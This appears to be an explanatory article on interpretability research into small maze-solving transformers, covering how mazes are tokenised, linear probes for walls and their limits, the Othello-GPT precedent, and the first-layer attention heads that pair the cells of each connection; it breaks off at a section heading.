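# How transformers trained to solve mazes represent walls and connections

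## How is a maze given to a transformer, and how can its workings be read?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary) and predicts the next one. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain the behaviour of such networks from their internal computations. Some of that work uses small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as maze solving, where the researcher knows exactly what a correct answer requires. Since 2023, researchers have trained transformers of roughly one to twenty million parameters to find the path through grid mazes, then looked inside them for a map, meaning an internal representation from which one can recover the maze's connections. The papers often call this map a "world model".

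The transformer receives a maze as a shuffled list of pairs of cells, rather than as the drawing a person would see. If it contains anything like a drawing, it learned that representation during training.

### A nine-cell maze, token by token

The main studies use the format of maze-dataset, an open-source Python library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues introduced in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023). Each maze starts as a lattice, a grid of cells with no open passages. An open passage between two neighbouring cells is a connection, and neighbours without a connection have a wall between them. The small maze below comes from Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), where *maze-dataset* uses it to illustrate how the library stores mazes. Each cell has a row and a column number, counted from zero at the top left, so (1,2) is the cell in row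 1 and column 2.

```
        col 0     col 1     col 2
row 0     o ------- o         o
          |         |         |
row 1     o         o ------- o
                              |
row 2     o ------- o ------- o
```

The lattice contains twelve pairs of neighbours. Eight of them are connections and four are walls. Let the path begin at (1,0) and end at (2,0). These cells touch, but a wall stands between them, and the only way round takes seven steps and passes through every cell except (0,2). Written out for training, the solved maze is a sequence of fifty tokens in four parts, each between an opening and a closing marker:

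| Part | Tokens between the markers | Tokens, with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list | (1,1) ↔ (1,2) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,0) ; (0,0) ↔ (1,0) ; (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (0,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (2,1) ↔ (2,2) ; (1,1) ↔ (0,1) ; | 34 |
| Origin | (1,0) | 3 |
| Target | (2,0) | 3 |
| Path | (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0) | 10 |

The double arrow is a single token, and so is the semicolon that ends each connection, called the separator token. Each connection therefore takes four tokens. If the opening marker is at position 0, the separator tokens are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32.

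Much of what the drawing shows is absent from this sequence. No token stands for a wall. To establish that (1,0) and (2,0) have a wall between them, the network would have to take in all eight connections and find that none of them joins the two. The order of the list carries no information either, because the library shuffles the connections, and in these examples either cell of a pair can come first. Nor do the cells have any built-in place on the lattice. The brackets and digits in "(0,1)" are there for human readers. What the network receives is an arbitrary vocabulary number, one per cell, and nothing about the numbers for (0,0) and (0,1) marks those cells as neighbours. As Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, point out, the vocabulary vectors are all at right angles to one another, so any spatial order among the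 cells has to come from training. (The network does get information about where a token stands in the sequence. It is the place in the maze that is missing.)

The input grows quickly with the size of the lattice. An n×n maze without loops, where every cell can be reached, has n² − 1 connections and (n − 1)² walls. The input for a 6×6 maze uses 140 tokens to list the 35 connections and none for the 25 walls.

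Other formats are possible. The maze-dataset library's documentation, *maze_dataset.tokenization*, describes options that list the walls instead of the connections, or that split each cell into a row token and a column token. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues count more than 5.8 million ways to turn a maze into text by combining the available options.

### How the library makes mazes

The basic generator is randomized depth-first search. It starts at a random cell, picks a random unvisited neighbour, opens the connection and moves there. When it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours, it goes back to the most recent cell that still has one and continues from there, until it has visited the whole lattice. Each new connection leads to an unvisited cell, so loops cannot form. In the resulting acyclic maze, exactly one path joins any two cells, so every puzzle has a single right answer.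 The library draws the origin and the target at random and finds the path between them with A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm.

In maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators*, one small change in the code produces a maze without forks by preventing the generator from backtracking. The generator stops at its first dead end, leaving a single corridor that doesn't necessarily fill the lattice. A solver only has to choose which way to set out from the origin and then follow the corridor.

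Percolation adds loops by removing each wall that the depth-first search left between neighbouring cells with probability p. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues set p to 0.1, so a 6×6 maze gains two or three connections on average. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) explains that the depth-first maze already joins all cells, so any added connection must close a loop. Two routes can then be equally short. The library stores only one of them, so a strict comparison with the stored path undercounts correct answers on these mazes.

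The library was built to provide this variety. A network trained on one kind of maze may learn methods that work only on that kind, and a researcher can test for this by changing only the maze generator.

### Training by next-token prediction

The network trains on millions of solved mazes. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Tokens in the adjacency list are largely unpredictable because their order is random, but the maze determines the tokens in the path. In the example, only (2,2) is correct after (1,2). Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained one of their two main models on all tokens and the other on the path tokens alone.

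No one gives the network the rules. Nothing prevents it from producing a path that goes through walls or connects cells from opposite corners, but it has seen no examples of such paths. To test a trained model, researchers give it the maze, the origin and the target. They add the token it rates most probable to the sequence and run the model again, repeating this until it produces the token that marks the end of the path. A complete path produced this way is called a rollout.

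### The residual stream and the attention heads

The usual way of describing what happens between input and prediction goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the network keeps a vector, the residual stream, which has between 128 and 512 entries in the main maze models. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds its own result:

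new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the vector, all later layers can use what an early layer wrote unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel for this reason.

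Only the attention heads move information between positions, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. So no position before the last connection in the adjacency list can hold the whole maze.

A head performs two operations. The first is query-key matching, which settles where the head looks. From the vector at the current position the head computes a query, and from every position it may look at, a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights sum to one. The second operation uses the output-value matrix, which settles what the head copies. The head multiplies the vector at each source position by this matrix, averages the results according to the weights, and adds the average to the stream at the current position. In symbols, with xⱼ for the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position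 j, and W_OV for the output-value matrix:

output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable. A researcher can study which tokens a head attends to without knowing what it copies from them, and can work out from the matrix alone what the head would copy from a given token.

The nine-cell maze shows why a single head is not enough to follow a connection. Suppose the path has reached (1,1) and the network must find the cells connected to it. A first-layer head can match the token (1,1) at positions 1 and 29 of the adjacency list, but the vectors there don't yet contain information about its partners, (1,2) and (0,1), which come two positions later. Attending directly to the partners doesn't help either, because in the first layer nothing in their vectors links them to (1,1). Some head must first combine information about both cells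 of a connection at one position, and only a head in a later layer can then use the result. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small language models, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, likewise appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

### Linear probes, and what they cannot prove

The vectors in the residual stream are just numbers, and no entry has a label. A linear probe is a tool for testing whether a given property is in there. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs the network on many mazes whose walls are known, and trains a linear classifier to tell from the vector whether a particular wall is present. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained one probe for each side of each cell, in each layer, on the vector at the marker that opens the path. For the cell at (x, y) and one of the four directions, the rule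 is:

wall present if (residual stream vector) · (probe vector for x, y and direction) > 0.5

For a nine-cell maze that makes 36 probes per layer. The test then uses mazes from outside the probes' training set.

The probe is restricted to a linear classifier because a more powerful trained model might work out the walls itself from raw information that the network had only stored. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the entries. The network's layers also read the stream through linear maps, so information that a linear probe can extract is in a form that a later layer could use.

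Even when a probe can decode information from one layer, later layers may not use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that the rest of the network can use. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), concluded that some common inferences from probe accuracy are much better supported than others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still ask researchers to consider what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

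*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026) examined sequence models that predict moves in a board game and whose activations let a probe read the board. The changes to the activations that would most affect the probe were almost at right angles to those that would most affect the predicted move. The probe and the prediction seemed to rely on separate parts of the vector, and the board read by the probe was more accurate than the model's moves. Probe accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the models used a board representation that in fact had little effect on their predictions.

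Researchers can test whether the network uses the information a probe finds by intervening on the activation. They change it to encode a different maze, for instance by adding a multiple of the probe's vector to the residual stream, then let the network continue and check whether its behaviour changes to fit. If the route now avoids a wall that exists only in the altered activation, the network was using that information.

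Probes can also miss properties that a network represents. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) observe in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* that using a probe requires assuming what form a property takes. If the network stores the property in some other form, the probe fails and the property seems to be absent.

### The precedent of Othello-GPT

The maze researchers modelled their work on a study of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games, each written as a list of moves. The network was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training.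 When Li and colleagues retrained it without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not simply have memorised its games.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained network, both kinds had error rates above 25%. To test whether the network used its representation of the board to predict moves, they altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. The predicted moves shifted to those that would be legal on the altered board.

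The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, and reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer. Adding the probe's vector to the residual stream was enough to flip a square. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average after this edit, compared with 2.72 without it. Late in the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, so Nanda and colleagues suspected that it also had simpler ways to find a move.

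The result has held up. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied a stricter test, comparing the probes with a baseline that predicts the board without working out any flips. The black-and-white probes closed only 45% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, while the linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls Othello-GPT the best-known case of its kind, but adds that the original nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves.

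### Why mazes, and what the team expected to find

The maze project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form teams to research risks from AI. In 2023, a team of nine led by Michael Ivanitskiy set out its plan in the post *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*. Mesa-optimization is the possibility that training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions for those that serve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the developers trained for. Some accounts of how AI systems could become dangerous assume a learned search of this kind. The team wanted to see how such a search works inside a network, and chose mazes because their structure and solutions are well understood.

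The team uses "search" to mean that the network explicitly considers possible future steps when it chooses the next one. A heuristic is a shortcut learned in training, such as a memorised solution to a pattern that recurs in many mazes. In the post, the team describes the two as ends of a continuum and acknowledges that it may be hard to tell a sophisticated search from a crude heuristic that happens to be good enough. The team also notes that small transformers may be unable to learn search at all.

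Several of its hypotheses describe particular mechanisms, which the nine-cell maze can illustrate. A lattice-adjacency head would attend from a given cell to all neighbouring cells, regardless of walls. From (1,1), it would attend to (0,1), (1,0), (1,2) and (2,1). An adjacency circuit would narrow these down to the connected cells, (0,1) and (1,2), by finding (1,1) in the adjacency list and looking up the cells paired with it. The team expected this to take at least two attention layers, for the reason given above.

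The team also had hypotheses about how the network chooses a route. Earlier work on a recurrent network that solved mazes from images suggested that it repeatedly discarded dead ends, which are cells other than the start and goal with only one remaining neighbour. The team thought the early layers of a transformer might do the same. In the example, discarding (0,2) is enough, since the remaining cells form the path. The network might also extend several possible paths in parallel and keep the shortest that reaches the target. The team also expected it to represent future steps in some way. At (1,2) the path can turn up to (0,2) or down to (2,2), and in an acyclic maze a wrong turn is final unless the solver backtracks, so a network that reliably turns the right way must already have something in its residual stream that depends on what lies beyond the fork. The team proposed to look for this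 with probes that test whether each cell lies on the rest of the path.

Under any of these ideas, a network with fewer layers than the path has steps cannot spend one layer on each step, so it would have to handle several steps at once. The post suggests it might treat a whole corridor between two forks as a single unit.

The team thought a model might memorise mazes, rely on heuristics (perhaps together with some internal representation of the maze), or search. They expected unfamiliar mazes to help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that had learned to search should cope better than the others with lattices of a new size, loops, or an open field with no walls.

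## Can the whole maze be read from a single token?

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can "faithfully reconstruct the entire maze" from the residual stream at one token. For the best model Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained, the probes were right about more than 90% of walls on average. This is a strong result for a network that received only shuffled pairs of cells. But it is weaker evidence for a complete map than the wording suggests, because small error rates add up over a maze and because a probe can get many walls right without any record of which cells are connected.

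### The two models

The team trained many transformers and studied two closely. The smaller, hallway, was trained only on mazes without forks, so it just had to follow a corridor. The larger, jirpy, was trained on mazes with forks, where it had to choose between paths.

| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
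| Entries in the residual stream | 128 | 256 |
| Training mazes | 3 million, forkless | 5 million, with forks, of varying size |
| Trained to predict | every token | path tokens only |

An appendix to the study swaps the two models' parameter counts, apparently by mistake. A standard transformer layer has roughly 12d² weights, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream, so six layers with d = 128 have about 1.2 million weights and twelve layers with d = 256 have about 9.4 million. A poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, also lists jirpy as the larger model.

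Most of jirpy's training mazes were sparse, meaning the generator stopped before reaching every cell of the lattice. The adjacency list of a sparse maze omits the unreached cells, and all their sides are walls, which matters when judging the probes.

The headline figure describes the most favourable case, because it comes from jirpy, which had the most accurate probes of any model in the sweep. The team picked jirpy because it solved mazes best, but some other models also solved mazes well even though the probes found no clear map in them.

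### Wall probes and their accuracy by layer

Each probe predicts a wall if its dot product with the vector at the marker that opens the path exceeds 0.5, halfway between the labels for an open side (0) and a wall (1). The marker is the last token of the input, so its position can receive information from the entire adjacency list. There is one probe for each layer, cell and direction, so a 6×6 lattice needs 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 across jirpy's twelve layers.

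Probe accuracy for jirpy, averaged over all cells and directions in 15,000 mazes, peaked at layer 2 and declined in later layers. Of the five models that solved mazes well and had probe accuracy above 90%, four had their best probes at layer 2 and one at layer 3. Models that solved mazes poorly often had their best probes in later layers, and those probes never exceeded 80% accuracy. In hallway, the probes found no clear map at any point in training.

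An early peak is consistent with the architecture, because the model needs at least two layers to pair up the cells of each connection and then collect the results at the path marker.

The decline is harder to interpret. The token that follows the path marker is always the origin, and copying the origin requires no knowledge of the walls. (Jirpy predicted it correctly in every test maze with forks, and in 87% of the forkless 6×6 mazes.) Late layers at this position may overwrite the map with the prediction, or change the map into a form that a linear probe cannot read. Because the model does not need the map to predict the origin, it is also unclear what the map is for. Later positions, where the model has to choose between directions, could retrieve it from the path marker, but the probes cannot show whether they do.

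A second method, the Tuned Lens, gave similar timing. It learns a linear map from each layer's vector to the final one, so researchers can read an early vector as a prediction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied it to the cells on jirpy's paths in 50 rollouts and measured how much probability went to neighbouring cells. After layer 2, connected neighbours gained probability relative to neighbours behind a wall, and the difference grew in later layers. However, this evidence comes from positions other than the path marker, and those positions can attend to the adjacency list directly.

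### From single walls to an entire maze

Of the 144 targets, 24 are outer sides of the 6×6 lattice. These are walls in every maze, so a probe can get them right by always predicting a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that one of the four probes on an edge cell, and two of the four on a corner cell, score 100% this way. The remaining 120 targets cover only 60 possible connections, because each connection appears twice, once from either side.

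In an acyclic maze that fills the lattice, 35 of those 60 connections are open. Answering "wall" at the border and "open" everywhere else, without seeing the maze, gets 24 + 70 = 94 of the 144 targets right, or 65%. The baseline for the 90% accuracy is therefore 65%, not 50%. If all the border answers are correct, an average of 90% over all targets corresponds to 88% in the interior.

The baseline is even higher for sparse mazes. If the generator stops after 20 cells, only 19 connections are open, so answering "wall" everywhere scores 74%. The exact baseline for jirpy depends on the mix of mazes in the test, and the study does not report it.

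The step from single connections to a whole maze is steeper than it looks. If each of the 60 connections has the same chance of being read correctly, and errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Accuracy per connection | Expected errors per maze | Mazes reconstructed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% |

These numbers illustrate why average accuracy cannot settle whether the probes recover "the entire maze". They are not an estimate for jirpy, whose training mazes were sparser and whose errors may well cluster in certain mazes or regions. Settling the question would require the share of mazes with no errors, but the study gives accuracy per wall. Its four randomly chosen reconstructions mark the walls that the probes missed or wrongly added. A single error can matter a lot, because losing one connection in an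 acyclic maze cuts the maze in two and leaves no route if that connection was on the path.

Treating the 60 probes' answers as independent is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because the connections of an acyclic maze constrain one another. According to *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, 32,565,539,635,200 acyclic mazes fill a 6×6 lattice, which is only about one in 35,000 of the possible sets of 60 answers. Any single error produces either a loop or a cut-off region, so a decoder that used these constraints could detect it and often repair it. Specifying one of these mazes takes about 45 bits, so a vector of 256 numbers has ample room for a complete map, and a lack of space doesn't explain the probes' errors.

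Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) are more restrained in the published workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. In its abstract, they write that the models learn to represent "the structure of mazes" linearly, and they no longer mention the entire maze.

### What token counts reveal

Even a perfect score would not show what information the probes had decoded. A map should record which cells are connected to which, but the adjacency list also contains simpler information about how often each cell appears. That count equals the cell's number of open sides, and it can be computed without knowing which cells are paired.

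In the smallest interesting case, this is enough. A 2×2 lattice has four possible connections, and an acyclic maze that fills it has three of them and one wall. The two cells beside the wall each have one open side, and the other two cells have two. The table shows how often the adjacency list names each cell:

| Wall between | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
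| (1,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The score is a linear probe for the wall between the two top cells. It multiplies the four counts by −½, −½, ½ and ½ and adds the results. Only the maze with that wall scores above 0.5, so the probe meets the study's rule and is always right, even though its input contains no pairs.

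Counts can go surprisingly far in larger mazes. In the nine-cell maze used earlier as an example, the list names the corner (0,0) twice, so both its sides towards the interior must be open. It names (1,0) only once. The connection to (0,0) accounts for that mention, so the other two sides of (1,0) are walls. Continuing in this way fixes all twelve possible connections. (A linear probe cannot carry out such a chain of deductions, but all the information it would need is in the counts.)

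There are also mazes that counts cannot distinguish:

```
     maze A                  maze B

o --- o --- o           o --- o --- o
|           |           |           |
o --- o     o           o     o     o
            |           |     |     |
o --- o --- o           o     o --- o
```

Every cell has the same number of open sides in both mazes, but two connections in the lower left are swapped with two walls. A probe that uses only these counts must give the same answers for both mazes, so it will be wrong about each of those four sides in one of the mazes.

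How well such a probe would do on a 6×6 lattice depends on the mazes. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each of the 60 connections is open or closed. The 36 counts then give 35 independent equations for 60 unknowns. One equation is redundant because, if the cells are coloured like a chessboard, the black cells' counts have the same total as the white cells'. The best linear probes on the counts would account for 35/60, or 58%, of the variance in the connections. By a rough calculation that treats their errors as normally distributed, these probes would be 85% to 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

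That is uncomfortably close to the figures for jirpy, but the comparison is rough. Depth-first mazes consist largely of corridors, whose cells all appear exactly twice, so the counts should be less informative there. They should be more informative in sparse mazes, because a cell missing from the list has walls on all sides. Only a measurement on the study's own mazes could show how much of the 90% can be explained by counting.

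A transformer can easily produce such counts. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) that one attention head can count exactly how often each token appears by attending equally to every position, provided the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Jirpy easily meets this condition, since its vectors have 256 entries and its vocabulary has a few dozen tokens. But each of its heads passes on only 16 numbers, so several heads would have to share the counting.

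The probes do best at layer 2, which suggests that something more than counting happens between the first layer and layer 2, though it doesn't show what. A single layer is enough to count, so if the probes relied only on counting, they should do about as well after the first layer.

### The controls that the study ran, and those it did not

Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared layers, models and stages of training, and these comparisons partly serve as a control. Weak maze solvers received the same kind of input as jirpy, but their probes stayed at or below 80%. Jirpy's own probes improved as its maze solving did. So taking in an adjacency list is not enough to give a transformer probe accuracy above 90%. However, better training could also improve a tally, for instance by separating the cells in the adjacency list more cleanly from the origin and the target.

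The study reports no probes on an untrained copy of jirpy or on token counts. Li and colleagues had run the untrained comparison for the Othello model, and it changed the interpretation of their results because their first linear probes did only a little better on the trained network than on one with random weights.

Probes can score well on an untrained network because its random weights mix the input but preserve much of the information in it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested linear probes for drug-likeness on a network trained to design molecules and on an untrained one. The probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, although only the trained network could design useful molecules. The study concluded that its probes were insensitive to what training had achieved. An untrained jirpy would spread its attention fairly evenly, and its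 random embeddings of a few dozen cells would be almost at right angles to each other, so its activations could already contain something close to a tally.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) uses another kind of control, in which a probe has to learn an arbitrary label for each word in addition to the real linguistic property. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, shows how much of the result could be the probe's own memorisation. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the arbitrary one. Memorisation is less of a concern for the maze probes, because they have only 256 weights each and were tested on mazes they had not seen.

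*Excess Separability* (August 2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen its test questions before. It calls for both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the data. For mazes, that classifier would have to include the token counts. A more direct test would use pairs of mazes such as A and B above. If the probes distinguish the two mazes, the activation must contain information about pairs of cells, regardless of the average accuracy.

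None of these controls would show that the model uses the map. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to intervene using the probes' directions had little success.

Later work has cited the single-token result more often than it has tested it. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (April 2026) presents the result as established in a survey of earlier research, and credits it to a different group. The closest new evidence comes from *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (September 2026), which studied a different architecture, a network that solves mazes by updating two internal states over several steps. Over those steps, the accuracy of linear probes for whether the start and the goal are connected rose from 78.6% to 94.5% in one state and from 61.2% to 92.3% in the other. Since the maze does not change, this rise must come from the network's computation. Probes with hidden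 layers gained up to another 17.4 points on the second state, so some of the information there was not in linear form. These findings make it more plausible that networks trained on mazes compute facts about connectivity, but the study did not test whether jirpy's activation holds a complete list of connections.

### Distances between the cell embeddings

The study also found spatial structure before the first layer, in the embeddings of the cells. All cells are equally different in the vocabulary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared the distance between two cells on the lattice, counted in rows plus columns, with the distance between their learned embeddings, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The two were correlated over short distances. In hallway, for example, cells close to each other on the lattice tended to have similar embeddings.

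The team says token order alone could not have taught the model this, because the library shuffles the adjacency list. This is only partly convincing, because shuffling changes the order of the connections but keeps the two cells of each connection together. Every step of a path also leads to a neighbouring cell. Over millions of mazes, (1,1) appears next to (0,1), (1,0), (1,2) and (2,1) but never next to (5,5), so a network that must predict what follows (1,1) benefits from giving those four cells related vectors.

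The embeddings can supply only the lattice, which all mazes share, because each embedding is a fixed entry in a table. The token (1,1), for example, gets the same vector in every maze. In the nine-cell example, a wall separates the neighbours (1,0) and (2,0), but their embeddings are exactly as close as they would be in a maze without that wall. Which neighbours are connected differs from maze to maze, so the model has to gather that from the adjacency list with its attention heads.

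## Which attention heads gather the connections?

In a December 2024 study, revised in March 2025, Spies and colleagues described first-layer attention heads that gather the connections in two maze-solving transformers. The heads copy both cells of a connection into the vector at the separator token that follows them. Each of these vectors records which two cells are connected, which a count of cell tokens cannot do. Mazes A and B above would produce different sets of separator vectors, even though each cell appears the same number of times in both.

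### Stan and Terry

Spies and colleagues trained a range of transformers and picked the best maze solver for each of two ways of encoding a token's position in the sequence. They nicknamed the two models Stan and Terry.

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Entries in the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
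| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Stan has a learned vector for each of 512 positions and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. This table of 512 × 512 numbers accounts for the whole difference in size between the models. Terry adds no position vector to the residual stream. Its rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between them depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

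Both models trained on 5×5 acyclic mazes that fill their grid and on sparse 6×6 acyclic mazes. The team placed all of these mazes on a 7×7 lattice so that all 49 cell tokens appeared in training, but no training maze filled the whole lattice.

### Looking one and three tokens back

In the nine-cell maze, the first connection is (1,1) ↔ (1,2), with its cells at positions 1 and 3 and its separator at position 4. Every connection takes four tokens, so the second cell is always one token before the separator and the first cell is three tokens before it. A head can therefore find both cells by their distance from the separator, whatever the maze's layout.

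All four of Terry's first-layer heads attend from the separators to these positions, and so do three of Stan's eight (heads 3, 5 and 7 in the study's numbering, which starts from zero). Stan's other five show no similar pattern.

These heads pair the two cells of each connection, which must happen before the model can follow it. After the first layer, the separator at position 4 contains information about both cells. A head in a later layer can attend to separators that contain information about (1,1) and copy the other cell from them.

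### Even and odd cells

Stan mostly uses separate heads to attend to the two cells of a connection, though one head could attend equally to both. The split follows the colours of a chessboard. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Neighbouring cells differ by one in either row or column, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. Head 3 attends mainly to the even cell and head 7 to the odd cell. Head 5 splits its attention more often, and sometimes attends to the odd cell in place of head 7.

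Applied to the first four connections of the nine-cell maze, the rule for heads 3 and 7 gives:

| Connection | Separator at | Head 3 attends to | Head 7 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) ↔ (1,2) | 4 | (1,1), 3 back | (1,2), 1 back |
| (2,1) ↔ (2,0) | 8 | (2,0), 1 back | (2,1), 3 back |
| (0,0) ↔ (1,0) | 12 | (0,0), 3 back | (1,0), 1 back |
| (2,2) ↔ (1,2) | 16 | (2,2), 3 back | (1,2), 1 back |

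In the second row the odd cell comes first, so the two heads swap distances. Between them they still collect both ends.

The parity rule also gives the separator nearly the same vector whether the maze library writes a connection as (1,1) ↔ (1,2) or as (1,2) ↔ (1,1), because (1,1) always goes through head 3 and (1,2) through head 7. The vectors may not be identical, since the heads can also copy some information about position. If one head always attended one token back and another three back, each cell would pass through a different output-value matrix depending on the order, and the separator would end up with two different vectors for one connection. It is not known whether avoiding this is why training produced the split. A single head with evenly divided attention would also be unaffected by the order.

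### How queries and keys produce the pattern

To attend to the right cell, head 3 has to combine two conditions: the token must be one or three places back, and it must be an even cell. The query-key products show how it can do so. In Stan's first layer, the vector at position i is the sum of a token embedding tᵢ and a position vector pᵢ. Leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, the score that position i gives to position j is:

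score = W_Q(tᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(tⱼ + pⱼ)

Here W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The score expands into four terms, and Spies and colleagues examined two. One is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, W_Q tᵢ · W_K tⱼ. They computed it for every pair of tokens in head 3 and found that the row for the semicolon's query stood out. The semicolon's products with the cell tokens form a chessboard pattern that favours even cells. In heads 5 and 7, the pattern favours odd cells.

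The other term, W_Q pᵢ · W_K pⱼ, depends only on the two positions. For head 3 it is strongly positive in a band just behind the current position, and the band appears at every fourth position, where the separators are. The team considers this the likely origin of the one-back and three-back pattern.

Neither term would be enough alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that being an even cell adds 5 to a token's score, that being one or three places back also adds 5, and that nothing else affects the score. The softmax function exponentiates scores to turn them into attention weights, so each 5 multiplies a token's weight by about 148. At the separator in position 100, the head can attend to 101 tokens, 25 of which are even cells. The position term alone would put 37% of the head's attention on each cell of the latest connection. The parity term alone would put 4% on each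 of the 25 even cells. Both terms together would put 85% on the even cell of the latest connection.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attention head can use position vectors to look back a fixed distance. The proof uses sinusoidal position vectors, whose entries are waves of different frequencies. One rotation matrix R shifts every such vector forward by ℓ places, so that R pⱼ = pⱼ₊ℓ. If the key matrix applies this rotation, the query-key product becomes pᵢ · pⱼ₊ℓ, which is largest when j = i − ℓ. The head then looks exactly ℓ tokens back from any position.

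Training adjusts each of Stan's 512 position vectors individually, so the vectors for late positions need not follow the rule that holds for early ones.

### What the heads write into the separator

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the output-value side of a head as the opaque half, because people can plot and read an attention pattern but can't name what the entries in the copied vectors represent. The first layer is easier to interpret than most because no earlier layer has changed the vectors at the cell positions, so the embeddings show what information is available to the heads.

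Spies and colleagues multiplied the embedding of each cell by the output-value matrix of each head and measured the length of the result. Head 3 produces long vectors for even cells and short ones for odd cells, so it would write comparatively little even if it did attend to an odd cell. Heads 5 and 7 produce long vectors mainly for odd cells. The parity split appears in both the weights that direct attention and those that determine what is copied. The calculation is better evidence than the attention patterns alone because it uses only the model's weights and doesn't depend on which mazes the team examined.

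For the connection (1,1) ↔ (1,2), the heads' main contribution to the separator is approximately:

A₃ · W₃ · t₍₁,₁₎ + A₇ · W₇ · t₍₁,₂₎ + whatever head 5 adds

A₃ and A₇ are the attention weights, W₃ and W₇ the output-value matrices, and t the embeddings of the two cells. If Stan divides its 512 entries equally among its eight heads, as is usual, each head can pass on 64 numbers. The 7×7 lattice has 25 even and 24 odd cells, so each head has more than enough dimensions to write a different direction for every cell of its colour. The lengths alone don't establish whether it does so. To test this, the team compared the sum above with features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same vectors, as the next section describes.

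### The shift after position 100

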